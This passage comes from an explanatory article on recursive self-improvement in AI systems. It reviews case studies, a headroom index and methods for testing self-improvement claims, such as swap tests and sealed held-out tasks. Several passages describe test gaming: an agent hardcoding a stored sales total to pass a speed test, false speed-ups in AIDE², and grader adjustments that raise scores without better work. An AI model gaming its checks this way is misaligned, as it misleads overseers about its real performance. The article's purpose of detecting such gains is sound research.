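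R-Zero fits the description of Level 3, since the AI generates its own practice problems and different results from the Solver would lead to different problems. But the system never decides what to change or how. Its designers decided that the weights would change, which algorithm would change them, and what makes a problem worth posing. Applying the six questions strictly would therefore put R-Zero at Level 1. It seems fairer to put its choice of practice problems at Level 3 and its training method at Level 1. RSIAgent is a more complete example of Level 3, since its agents set their own exploration tasks and target gaps in what they know.

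### The tax agent that learns from accountants' corrections

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, a promising candidate for Level 4. OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built the system for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms, and it processed 7,000 American tax returns in one season.

An accountant uploads a client's documents, Tax AI drafts the return, and the accountant corrects and files it. The system compares its draft with the filed return field by field. Some differences are errors, but others come from an accountant's preference or a figure carried over from last year, so the system groups similar differences for people to review. After this review, a recurring error becomes a set of test cases with the source documents and correct answers, which goes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

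Suppose Tax AI keeps leaving out the number of days a property was rented at a fair price. Codex looks for the cause. Tax AI may have no field for this number, it may have misread the document, or the value may have been lost before it reached the tax software. Codex changes the code, runs the new test cases and then a broader set to check whether anything else broke, and sends the change to the engineers, who decide whether to release it. Ambiguous cases go back to the product team.

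The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields correct rose from a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that Tax AI saves accountants about a third of their preparation time and raises throughput by about 50%. These are nearly the same claim, because someone who needs two thirds of the time per return can do one and a half times as many. One senior accountant's preparation time fell from 180 hours to 15, but a saving of more than 90% can't be typical.

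The rise from a quarter to 86% is large, especially since Tax AI was moving on to more complex returns, which should have lowered the score. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to Codex, because OpenAI's post has no comparison group and engineers were developing the product throughout. Rental properties alone took about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight" to reach 90% precision and recall, meaning about 90% of the values Tax AI entered were right and it found about 90% of the values it should have. Accountants may also have raised the score by learning which documents to upload.

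Codex may adjust the grader when the grader counts a harmless difference as an error. This is sensible, and engineers review the changes, but these adjustments can raise the score without improving any returns. The team could rule this out by running the launch version and the latest version on the same returns with the same grader.

Tax AI turns feedback from deployment into lasting changes, as Level 4 requires, but it doesn't choose its experience. Clients and accountants determine which returns come in and which errors get corrected, so a strict reading of the scale would leave it at Level 2. The engineers' role is also hard to judge because the post does not give the number of Codex's proposals they rejected or rewrote.

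In one claim that comes closer to recursion, Srinivasan and colleagues say that the work on rental properties left reusable code and testing conventions that made it easier to support other complicated parts of a tax return. If so, one round of improvement helped the next. But people and Codex produced those conventions together, and the post gives no figures for how long the later parts took.

### The 72 companies and the industrial case studies

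The researchers also reviewed public material from 72 companies and teams, according to Machine Heart. This partly makes up for the bias towards academic work in the paper count, since companies have the real users and large training budgets. But it introduces another bias, because companies have little reason to publish loops that failed or to explain loops that give them an advantage. Even OpenAI's post about the tax agent, which is unusually detailed for a company publication, lacks a comparison group and the number of rejected changes. A company may therefore be given a low level only because it has disclosed little.

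Machine Heart reports results from ModelBest, Humanlaya, Tencent and Xiaohongshu. It also names ModelBest as a partner of the group that led the work, so ModelBest has a stake in the paper. Press reports do not list the other three among the authors' institutions, but those lists are incomplete. Any company that reports on its own improvement loop has an interest in the outcome, whether or not its employees helped write the paper.

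At Humanlaya, the rate of critical defects fell from 9.0% to 3.7% over four rounds, a drop of nearly 60%, or about a fifth per round if the rounds helped equally. The strength of this evidence depends on how many items the company checked. If it checked 100 per round, a fall from 9 defects to about 4 could easily be chance, but if it checked 1,000, a fall from 90 to 37 would be hard to explain by chance. The later items might also have been easier. To test this, the company could run the original system on the final round's items and have reviewers look for defects without knowing which system produced each output.

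ModelBest's speed-ups range from 1.15 to 1.9 times, meaning the work takes 13% to 47% less time. A speed-up is fairly easy to verify, provided that the faster version still gives the same results, but its value depends on what became faster. If the improved part takes up a fifth of the total running time, making it 1.9 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 10%. For self-improvement, the most important comparison is with an ordinary automatic tuning program, or an experienced engineer, given the same time and computing power. Without that comparison, a speed-up shows that improvement was possible, but not that an AI agent was a particularly good way to achieve it.

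Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, measures its result with a ranking score. Companies usually calculate such scores from past behaviour, for example by checking whether the posts people clicked on appear near the top, so a better score does not guarantee that people will like the new order. To find out whether they do, Xiaohongshu would need to show the old ranking to a random half of its users and the new one to the rest.

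Tencent's Hunyuan team worked on nanochat, a small open-source project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that contains everything needed to train a simple chatbot. The model's score went from 0.9109 to 0.9015 bits per byte, a measure of how well it predicts text, where lower is better. If the model's predictions were used to compress a million bytes of text, the compressed file would shrink from about 113,900 bytes to about 112,700. This 1% improvement adds up over a passage, so on average the improved model gives the correct next hundred bytes, roughly a sentence, nearly twice the probability that the original did.

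Whether the gain is real depends on how much the score varies between identical training runs. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and keeps the one with the best score, that score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average by luck. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.001, luck produces an apparent gain of 0.0025, about a quarter of what Hunyuan's team found. If it is 0.004, luck produces 0.01, more than the entire gain. The team could check whether the gain is real by training the original and final versions several times each, with different random starting weights, and scoring them on text that the search never used.

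## Where there is room to improve and how costly changes are to check

Gaining one percentage point on a benchmark halves the errors of a model that scores 98%, but makes little difference to one that scores 10%. To compare progress across fields, the Chinese researchers therefore calculate how much of the room for improvement models have used up. Machine Heart's promotional article is the source for their formula, data and projection.

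### The Headroom-Closed Index

The Headroom-Closed Index (HCI) is the share of the gap between an early leading score on a benchmark and full marks that models have since closed:

$$\text{HCI} = \frac{\text{current score} - \text{baseline}}{100 - \text{baseline}} \times 100$$

The baseline is the 90th-percentile score from the benchmark's first year in the dataset. If the baseline is 60 out of 100 and the current score is 80, models have gained 20 of the 40 available points, so the HCI is 50. A rise from 90 to 95 also gives an HCI of 50. The formula needs a known best possible score. It would not work for Tencent's nanochat result, because nobody knows the lowest number of bits per byte a model could reach.

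Machine Heart reports one value per field, so it has to combine several benchmarks, and the result depends on how they are weighted. If a field has three benchmarks with HCIs of 90, 50 and 20, counting each benchmark equally gives a value of 53. Counting each test result equally gives 81 if the first benchmark has ten times as many results as either of the others. Equal weights for benchmarks seem better, because popularity is a poor guide to a benchmark's importance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses equal weights in its *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, which averages three benchmarks that cover writing code, working in a terminal and answering questions about a codebase.

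The dataset has 393 observations from ten fields, covering 2023 to 2026. Cybersecurity agents had an HCI of 91.9 in 2026, frontier mathematics 86.4 and graduate science 85.8. Software engineering was lower, at 52.6. Tool-using agents, which complete tasks by operating other programs, were at 39.9, up from 8.2 within the year.

The index compares each field only with its own early scores on its own tests, so these values do not mean that AI is better at science than at programming. Graduate science benchmarks typically consist of questions with known answers, and answering them is a small part of a scientist's job. The cybersecurity value is similarly limited. The security company Irregular explains in *Introducing SOLVE+* that finding and exploiting software flaws is only one of the abilities a full cyber operation requires, so a high score on such challenges does not measure the others.

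The agents may also have changed less than the jump in tool use suggests. Many of their tasks have several steps, and one mistake can spoil the whole task. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 78% to 91%, the share of ten-step tasks it completes rises from about 8% to about 39%. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore produce a rise about as large as the one in the index.

### How much the values depend on the tests

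The 393 observations average about 39 per field, or roughly ten per field each year, so some baselines may be calculated from only a few scores. For example, if models score 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 in a benchmark's first year, the 90th percentile, interpolated between the top two scores, is 52. Without the best model, it is 37. If the current score is 80, leaving out that one model raises the HCI from 58 to 68.

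The baseline also depends on when a benchmark enters the dataset. If models had already reached 75 by then, a current score of 80 gives an HCI of only 20, compared with 50 for a baseline of 60. The baseline matters much less when the current score is near full marks. A score of 98 gives an HCI of 92 with a baseline of 75 and 95 with a baseline of 60. The HCI values for cybersecurity, mathematics and science are therefore less sensitive to the baseline than those for software and tool use.

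Flawed questions make the remaining room look larger than it is. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of a benchmark's questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90. If the baseline is 60 and the current score is 80, models have closed two thirds of the real gap, but the HCI is 50. A perfect model would have an HCI of 75, and a model could exceed that only by reproducing mistakes in the key.

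The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), models rewrite the live collaboration system of a real product that had kept crashing. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while the two human reference scores were 89 and 96. With the older Claude Opus 4.7's score of 33.5 as the baseline, the HCI on this test would be 86, far above the 52.6 for software engineering as a whole. But the test uses a single codebase, so a model that suits it could do unusually well.

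A different software benchmark gives the opposite impression. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score of 41.5% in March on tasks that include shipping systems and diagnosing failures. A new benchmark like this starts with an HCI near zero because its first-year scores set the baseline. Averaging its HCI with that of Every's test would put software engineering at about 43 without any change in the models.

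This penalises fields whose developers keep replacing their tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. Software developers have been especially quick to replace theirs. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a shift from SWE-Bench Verified, with 500 tasks in Python, to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* already names three newer benchmarks that could replace the SWE-bench family. This turnover may partly explain software's low HCI.

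Scores have also risen since the preprint came out. In November, 虎嗅's *递归自我改进* (2026) reported that a system called ELITE had raised a score on SWE-Bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% by changing the harness, without changing the underlying model. That closes 64% of the gap to full marks, which suggests that the September value for software is already out of date. The 64% is not an HCI, because it is measured from ELITE's own starting point rather than the benchmark's first-year baseline.

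Estimating how difficult each benchmark is could avoid some of these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Its scores still depend on which benchmarks are included, however. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much that choice matters by recalculating models' scores using only the benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Publishing the HCI with each benchmark left out in turn would be a similar check and would take little work.

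### A projection that closes 78% of every gap

The researchers also offer an illustrative projection of how far each field could still go:

$$R = 100 - 0.22 \times (100 - \text{HCI})$$

For software engineering, the remaining gap is 100 − 52.6 = 47.4 points. Multiplying by 0.22 leaves 10.4 points, so $R$ is 89.6. For tool-using agents, a gap of 60.1 points shrinks to 13.2, and $R$ is 86.8. The same formula gives the rows for the other three fields in this table.

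| Field | HCI in 2026 | Projected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agents | 91.9 | 98.2 | 6.3 |
| Frontier mathematics | 86.4 | 97.0 | 10.6 |
| Graduate science | 85.8 | 96.9 | 11.1 |
| Software engineering | 52.6 | 89.6 | 37.0 |
| Tool-using agents | 39.9 | 86.8 | 46.9 |

The gain is 0.78 × (100 − HCI), so the field with the lowest HCI always gains the most. Replacing 0.22 with 0.5 would lower the projection for software to 76.3 and for tool use to 70.0, but tool use would still gain the most. The formula is therefore no evidence that self-improvement will help tool-using agents more than mathematicians' assistants.

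Everything else depends on the number 0.22, which doesn't follow from the definition of the index or the five values in the table. The projection also has no date. Tool-using agents closed about 35% of their remaining gap when they went from 8.2 to 39.9. If they closed the same share of the remaining gap each year, they would take about three and a half years to close 78%.

ELITE's 64% suggests that 78% is not absurd for software, provided the benchmark's tasks played no part in choosing the changes to the harness. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, gives a more sobering comparison. It lets agents work on 134 real-world tasks for up to 12 hours, learning from the results as they go, and fits a curve to their average score over time:

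$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half that ceiling, and $\beta$ determines how steep the curve is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling is 55%, the halfway time is 0.8 hours and $\beta$ is 0.93. The curve gives a score of about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. Even with unlimited time, the agent would close only about 35% of the gap between its one-hour score and 100%.

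The fitted ceilings for the five models range from 0.34 to 0.63. GLM 5.1 has the highest, but its fitted curve reaches only about 38% after 12 hours, so its ceiling depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiment. EdgeBench also keeps the model fixed, whereas recursive self-improvement could produce a better one. The ceilings therefore don't limit the researchers' projection, but they make it hard to assume that more rounds of learning will close most of any gap.

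Using the same 78% for every field is also doubtful. Epoch AI models the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of a model's general capability. On a typical curve of this kind, raising a score from 10% to 80% takes more than twice the capability gain needed to raise it from 90% to 98%, although both close about 78% of the gap to 100%. If benchmarks behave this way, the fields with the most room to improve would need the largest capability gains to meet the projection.

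### Why software is ahead

The HCI measures room for improvement, but an improvement loop also requires a way to tell which changes work. According to The Rundown AI, the Chinese researchers see coding as the clearest route to RSI because tests give immediate feedback on software changes. Feedback is slower and more expensive in robotics, science and medicine.

The number of trials needed to check a change depends mainly on the size of its effect, so checking takes longer in some fields largely because each trial takes longer. Suppose a change raises a system's success rate on a task from 80% to 85%. A developer needs roughly 900 trials of each version to have a good chance of telling this gain from luck. A coding agent can run these 1,800 short trials in parallel, perhaps within an hour or two. A robot that needs three minutes per trial, including reset time, would take 90 hours.

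Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a simple software cycle in which an agent edits its own code, runs the test suite and keeps the new version if it passes more tests. It can then start again immediately. If an edit breaks the program, the agent restores the old version and loses only some computing time. Shen and colleagues add that such loops usually improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its developers measure improvement.

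Software that deals with customers needs more caution. *CARE* (2026) presents a customer-service system that automatically reviews past work, traces errors to their causes and trains its model. A new version must pass evaluation and deployment checks before customers use it. Errors are still fairly easy to reverse, but a customer may already have missed out on a refund because of a bad answer.

Even in digital loops, checking is a large expense. 虎嗅's overview cites a study called "RSI Tax", in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. Proposing changes for free would therefore save only about 6% to 25% of the total, while cheaper or better-chosen tests would save much more.

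#### Science

Suppose an AI system looks for an additive that makes a battery last longer. It proposes a compound, a laboratory builds cells with and without it, and machines charge and discharge them until they wear out. If one charge and discharge takes four hours, 1,000 of them take 167 days. The laboratory can test many cells at once, but the system still has to wait that long before it can use the full results to choose its next compound.

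The laboratory could instead measure wear after 50 charges, which takes about eight days. This makes the loop twenty times faster, but a compound that slows early wear might cause a failure later. It would still have to test some batteries to the end to learn how well the short test predicts their lifetime.

Finding out whether the system has become better at research takes even longer. One test can show whether a compound works, but comparing a new way of choosing compounds with the old one requires several searches with each method. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes AI systems for open-ended scientific research, points out that an update to such a system can change which problems it selects, what evidence it gathers and how it judges success. For example, the battery system might appear to improve because it has switched to easier compounds. The paper recommends testing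 each change both separately and within the whole research loop, on tasks chosen by someone outside the system.

Some physical experiments are much faster than battery tests. 虎嗅 also describes JARVIS, a system that completed a full cycle of work on an electronic filter by itself. The filter is meant to block signals at 60 hertz, the frequency of mains electricity in North America. Its first version reduced them by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of their original amplitude, which an instrument can measure in seconds. The battery loop is slower because it has to wait for batteries to wear out, a delay that not all experiments share.

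#### Robotics

At the 2026 World Robot Conference, Wang Xingxing of the Chinese robot maker Unitree described a cycle the company is exploring. A large model searches existing research and writes control code, the code runs in simulation and then on a real robot, and the results feed into the next attempt. *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (DoNews, 2026) reports this and notes that every trial on a real robot uses up equipment, time and labour.

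Suppose the code is meant to help a robot carry a full cup across a room. A simulated robot can drop thousands of cups overnight, but each time a real one fails, someone has to wipe the floor and put out a new cup, and a fall could damage the robot. Zhou and colleagues add that sensors cannot monitor the physical world as completely as a computer can record a digital environment. If the cup spills, the log may not show whether the cause was the grip, a wet handle or a bump in the floor. Some accidents are also irreversible, especially if people work nearby.

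Running most of the trials in simulation saves resources, and a self-improvement loop can include a safety condition. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simulated robot keeps a new rule only if the rule makes it succeed more often without making it less safe. But a simulator can be wrong about friction or the way water moves, and code selected for its score there may rely on those errors, so trials on real robots are still necessary. DoNews places most current work on robots at Levels 2 and 3 of the Chinese researchers' scale, with Level 4 appearing mostly in simulation.

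Robotics can progress quickly even when feedback is slow. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) analyses benchmarks in which robots handle objects. On RoboDojo, released in July, the best control system scores at least 50% on 44% of the tasks. If progress on the benchmark continues at its recent pace, that share will reach 90% in June 2027, while a forecast based on robots' general capability gives September 2027. However, people in many laboratories still do much of the work behind this progress, so the field can advance quickly even if a single robot is slow to improve itself.

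#### Medicine

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. The system finds a pattern in past cases and proposes a new rule. The hospital first tries the rule on old records, then runs it alongside doctors without showing them its advice, and finally uses it for a random half of new patients. Thirty days later, the hospital checks how many of those who went home have had a heart attack.

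If the rate is 2% under the old rule and 1.5% under the new one, the hospital needs about 10,800 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 20 patients a day, that takes three years. A software agent could go through thousands of cycles in that time. If the new rule is worse, restoring the old one does not undo the harm to patients.

Ordinary hospital records are a poor substitute for this experiment because doctors respond to the advice. If the system warns of a heart attack and doctors prevent it, the records contain a warning but no heart attack, which looks like a false alarm. Training on such records could teach the system to stop giving its most useful warnings.

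Some medical tasks are faster to check. Researchers can test a system that looks for tumours in scans on thousands of old scans with known biopsy results. That would show how well it recognises tumours, but not whether earlier detection helps patients live longer.

#### Feedback and capability

The order of the fields could simply reflect that AI companies employ programmers and train their models heavily on code. *MetaRSI / RSI2* offers evidence that checking matters independently of this. It counts 55 closed improvement loops in 22 domains and finds that they appear where results can be checked, rather than where AI is most capable. Robotic manipulation has such a loop although robots are still fairly bad at it, while clinical decision support lacks a target that a program can score. The paper concludes that anyone who wants to extend self-improvement to more domains should build better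 ways of checking results.

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, likewise rank types of feedback, with formal verification, where a program checks a proof, at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that demonstrated gains roughly follow this order. Neither comparison is an experiment, and researchers may choose easily checked problems because papers on them are easier to write. But reliable feedback that is easy to get clearly allows more useful cycles, so it probably explains a good part of software's lead.

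Software therefore looks promising on both the HCI and the feedback argument, because it has plenty of room left to improve and most changes are quick to test. Graduate science has a much higher HCI, but mainly because models already answer nearly all the available exam questions correctly. Testing a change in the battery laboratory still takes five months.

### How a passed software test can mislead

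A test checks only the cases its developers thought of. Suppose an agent has to speed up a program that calculates a company's monthly sales. The agent finds that the test always uses the figures for March, so it changes the program to return a stored March total on every run. The program passes the test and its running time falls by 99%, but it gives the company the wrong total in April.

Real loops produce errors of this kind. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, mentions false speed-ups in AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another's code. The blogger considers hidden tests and private scoring more effective than instructions not to cheat. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that updates to Terminal-Bench now mostly make its tasks harder to cheat on, and warns that a weak judge produces "a confidently worse system that scores higher".

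A test can also be accurate but miss problems that appear later. An agent might fix a bug by copying the same 50 lines into six places. Every test passes, but the next engineer who changes those lines has to find all six copies. Security flaws and failures under heavy traffic can also stay hidden for months, so feedback on some qualities of software is as slow as feedback on a battery. This may be one reason people remain so involved. According to 虎嗅, AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction.

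Unreliable tests are more dangerous when testing is fast, because a loop can try so many changes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are real improvements, and the tests accept all 20 and reject 95% of the others. The tests still accept 49 changes that are useless or harmful, about 70% of everything the agent keeps. Repeating the same tests would not help if they never examine what is wrong with those 49 changes. The developers would need different tests, including held-out tasks.

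## How to test whether a system has become better at improving itself

A system is at Level 5 if it changes its improver and keeps using the new version, even if the new version is worse. Finding out which version is better takes an experiment.

According to press accounts of the preprint, the Chinese researchers ask four things about any improvement: whether people can measure it independently, whether it lasts, whether it transfers to other tasks, and whether people can undo it. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has learned to handle orders that arrive in two deliveries. The engineers could measure the gain on emails the agent has never seen, then repeat the measurement after a restart and again a month later, in case a newer fix has broken the old one. To check transfer, they could try the agent on a related problem, such as refunds for half an order. Finally, they could restore the previous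 version. This is mainly a safety measure, but if the score stays high without the change, the engineers also learn that the gain came from something else.

All four answers can be "yes" for an agent whose improver has never changed. The same questions apply to a new improver, but its quality is harder to measure because it can only be judged by the systems it produces.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

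Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that developers make about self-improving systems. The product claim is that the final system performs better than the initial one. The other four are process claims, which are about the improvement loop itself.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | Scores of both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader | A higher score on the tasks used to choose changes |
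| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Held-out scores at rounds chosen in advance | A held-out score at the end only |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when it starts afresh | Two or more independent runs of the whole loop, with the spread of results | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better systems than an earlier one from the same start | A swap test | A better final system, or permission to edit the improver |
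| Compounding | The gains from better improvers grow over time | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost | Scores that rise faster and faster during development |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A loop might gain five points in the first round of every run and nothing in later rounds, so the gain is repeatable but does not accumulate. An improver can also get better while the gains per round shrink, because the system it works on is nearing the maximum score. Developers therefore need evidence for each claim they make, but not for the others. Testing all five claims takes six steps, and the last few take far more resources than the rest.

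### Sealing the held-out tasks

Before the loop starts, someone outside it stores the held-out tasks where neither the improver nor the evaluator can read them. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate controller that holds the test data and version records, and the improver cannot edit this controller. The developers should also decide in advance which versions to score. If they score thirty versions on the held-out tasks and report the best one, they have used those tasks for selection.

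To see why this matters, consider a loop in which no change helps. It scores its initial system and then 99 proposals, all exactly as good as the initial system. Each score is the same true value plus random noise, and the loop accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the best so far. For proposal number $i$, this means having the highest of $i+1$ scores. As all the systems are equally good, each of these scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is $1/(i+1)$. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

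$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

About two of these come in the first ten proposals and the rest over the remaining 89. The run looks just like a real one in which progress was quick at first and then improvements became harder to find.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, luck raises the best of 100 scores by about 2.5 standard deviations, as in the nanochat example. If an agent has an 80% chance of answering each of 400 test emails correctly, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400}$, or 2 percentage points. After 99 changes that have no effect, the best score would therefore be about 85% on average, and the agent would seem to have improved by 5 points. On held-out emails, the average gain would be zero.

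The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports three complete runs of AIDE², the system in which one agent rewrites another's code. The main run had 99 proposals, and the three runs accepted seven, four and two changes, an average of 4.3. A loop that made only useless proposals would accept about as many. The better evidence for AIDE² is that its agents also scored higher on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

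Selection by luck occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of their best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

The calculation assumes that the noise in each score is independent. If some emails happen to be hard for every version, the versions share part of the noise and the apparent gain is smaller. Developers can estimate the apparent gain in their own loop by running it with shuffled feedback, so that any gain must come from selection. They can also guard against false gains by using a published rule for accepting changes, such as REUSE, which accounts for repeated use of the same test data. In its developers' experiments, the share of false acceptances fell to zero, from as much as 20.7% under existing methods.

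### Choosing an independent grader

Held-out tasks are not enough if the grader that scores the systems on them makes the same mistakes as the evaluator that decides which changes to keep. Suppose the shop agent's evaluator is a language model that overrates long, polite answers. The agent's answers will get longer and more polite, and if the same model grades the held-out emails, it will overrate those answers too.

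Let $u$ be a system's true quality and $b$ the evaluator's bias in that system's favour. Chen and colleagues write the grader's score as

$$\hat{a} = u + \lambda b + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is random error that averages zero and $\lambda$ measures how much of the evaluator's bias the grader shares. With the same model used in the same way, $\lambda$ is 1. With a grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias, it is 0. Subtracting the initial system's score from the final system's gives, on average,

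$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{initial}})$$

If longer answers raise the bias from 2 points to 12 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the measured gain is 6 points for an agent that has not improved. Using more held-out emails would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

Choosing a grader from a different company does not guarantee a low $\lambda$. In the self-play experiment, the share of outputs that the model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers.

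To estimate $\lambda$, developers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a panel of experts. They should compare the grader with this reference on outputs produced after the improvement run, since those outputs may contain mistakes that were absent from anything the grader scored before. In the shop, experienced staff could score a few hundred replies without knowing which version wrote them.

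### Fixing the budget

An improvement loop makes many model calls, and a simpler use of the same resources might have produced the same gain. A budget-matched comparison tests this by spending the same amount on an alternative, such as running a longer search with the original improver, or having the initial system attempt each task many times and keeping the best attempt. If a loop that costs $2,000 gains 6 points and a $2,000 search with an unchanged improver gains 5, changing the improver has contributed about one point.

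Developers have to state what they are holding equal. When they compare two finished agents, each should have the same resources for answering an email. When they compare two loops, both have to use the same amount of resources for searching and training. Whether a loop is worth running depends on all the resources it uses, including those that go into failed candidates and the hours people spend repairing the harness.

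Improvers given the same time limit may use very different amounts of it. Qu and colleagues gave every improver ten rounds of up to three hours each. In their most open-ended setting, a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which was improving itself, used almost 29 of the 30 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the same initial system, finished in about an hour and a quarter. Comparing only their final scores would confuse how good an improver is with how long it keeps working. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends also reporting how performance changes with the budget, which avoids much of this problem.

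### Rerunning the whole loop

To test repeatability, the developers return to the initial system and run the entire loop again with new random choices. Testing one finished system ten times takes much less computation, but it measures only how much that system's score varies.

Two successful runs are fairly weak evidence. A loop that was as likely to make a system worse as better would succeed twice in a row 25% of the time, and five times in a row about 3% of the time. The number of runs needed depends on what the developers want to estimate, such as the average gain or the probability of any gain.

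Each version within a run builds on earlier ones, so the versions are not independent observations. If a lucky change enters in round 2, every later version inherits it, and thirty versions from one run may provide little more evidence than one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore recommends estimating uncertainty across independent runs and allowing for the dependence within each run.

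### The swap test

Even if a loop passes all these checks and its gains grow from round to round, the improver may not be getting better, because the system it works on has also changed.

To illustrate the problem, Chen and colleagues describe two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 starting from A and 0.8 starting from B, perhaps because B needs only one small repair to work. A run begins with an earlier improver working on A and ends with a later improver working on B.

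| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | **0.1** (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | **0.8** (observed) |

The later improver appears to be better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The observations would be the same if the earlier improver always gained 0.1 and the later one always gained 0.8. The run doesn't contain enough data to distinguish these two possibilities, because it includes only two of the four cells.

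In general, let $g(s, I)$ be the expected gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$. A better improver is one for which

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

with the same $s$ on both sides. A run produces gains only for the pairs of system and improver that it happens to go through. If each system always comes with the same improver, more runs fill in the same cells again and the problem remains.

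In a swap test, researchers copy one starting system, let the earlier improver work on some copies and the later improver on others with equal budgets, and then score the results on held-out tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same design as a "paired probe", and Srikanth and colleagues call theirs an "ignition test". According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, the Chinese preprint also covers comparisons of original and revised improvers under matched budgets.

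The copies have to be identical, with the same weights, memory and harness. Equal scores are not enough, as A and B both score zero. Anything that belongs to the improver moves with it, including its code and its memory of past improvement work. The researchers also need a faithful copy of the earlier improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) says the way to get one depends on where the improver's knowledge is. If it is in the weights, they need a saved copy of the earlier ones. If the improver looks things up in a memory, they need that memory as it was at the time. If the improver consists of code or prompts, the earlier text is enough.

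Memory is the factor most likely to spoil the test. Chen and colleagues did not count one published comparison as a swap test, because the records carried over to the new tasks included parts of solutions. An improver with such records could do better without a better method.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes two versions of the test. Researchers can give both improvers the same records of experience, which tests how well each uses them, or let each improver gather its own, which also tests how well it chooses what to gather. Using the same records makes the comparison cleaner, but it would underrate an improver whose main strength is choosing useful experience.

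Many researchers instead run a loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. This is a good test of whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the improvers are no longer starting from the same system.

### One swap test with invented numbers

The results and quantities in this example are invented. The test compares the bicycle shop's old nightly procedure (one fix, tested on 50 emails) with its new one (three fixes for each recurring problem, each tested on 300). The agent's score on held-out emails rose by 2 points in the month before the switch and by 5 in the month after. The engineers want to know whether the new procedure caused the larger gain.

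They make 16 copies of the agent as it was on the day of the switch and arrange them in eight pairs. Both copies in a pair get the same randomly chosen month of archived conversations. They then run the old procedure on one copy and the new procedure on the other.

The engineers set the budget at 18,000 test answers per copy, which is enough for the old procedure to test 360 fixes and the new one to test 60 fixes for 20 problems. If they had given both procedures 30 nights instead, the old one would have used only 1,500 test answers, and the new one could have used many times more.

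Afterwards, each copy answers 5,000 held-out emails, and a program compares its decisions with those that experienced staff made at the time. The table gives three possible outcomes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the eight differences within pairs.

| Outcome (invented) | Gain with old procedure | Gain with new procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 2.4 points | 4.1 points | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
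| Inconclusive | 3.0 points | 3.4 points | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| Refutes the claim | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | −1.6 (−2.4 to −0.8) |

If the difference is −1.6, the new procedure is worse, even though the agent improved faster after adopting it. Perhaps the courier had just cancelled its Saturday collections, causing a wave of similar complaints that either procedure would have dealt with. Given the same amount of testing, the old procedure can try six times as many fixes, and it also catches problems that come up only once or twice a month.

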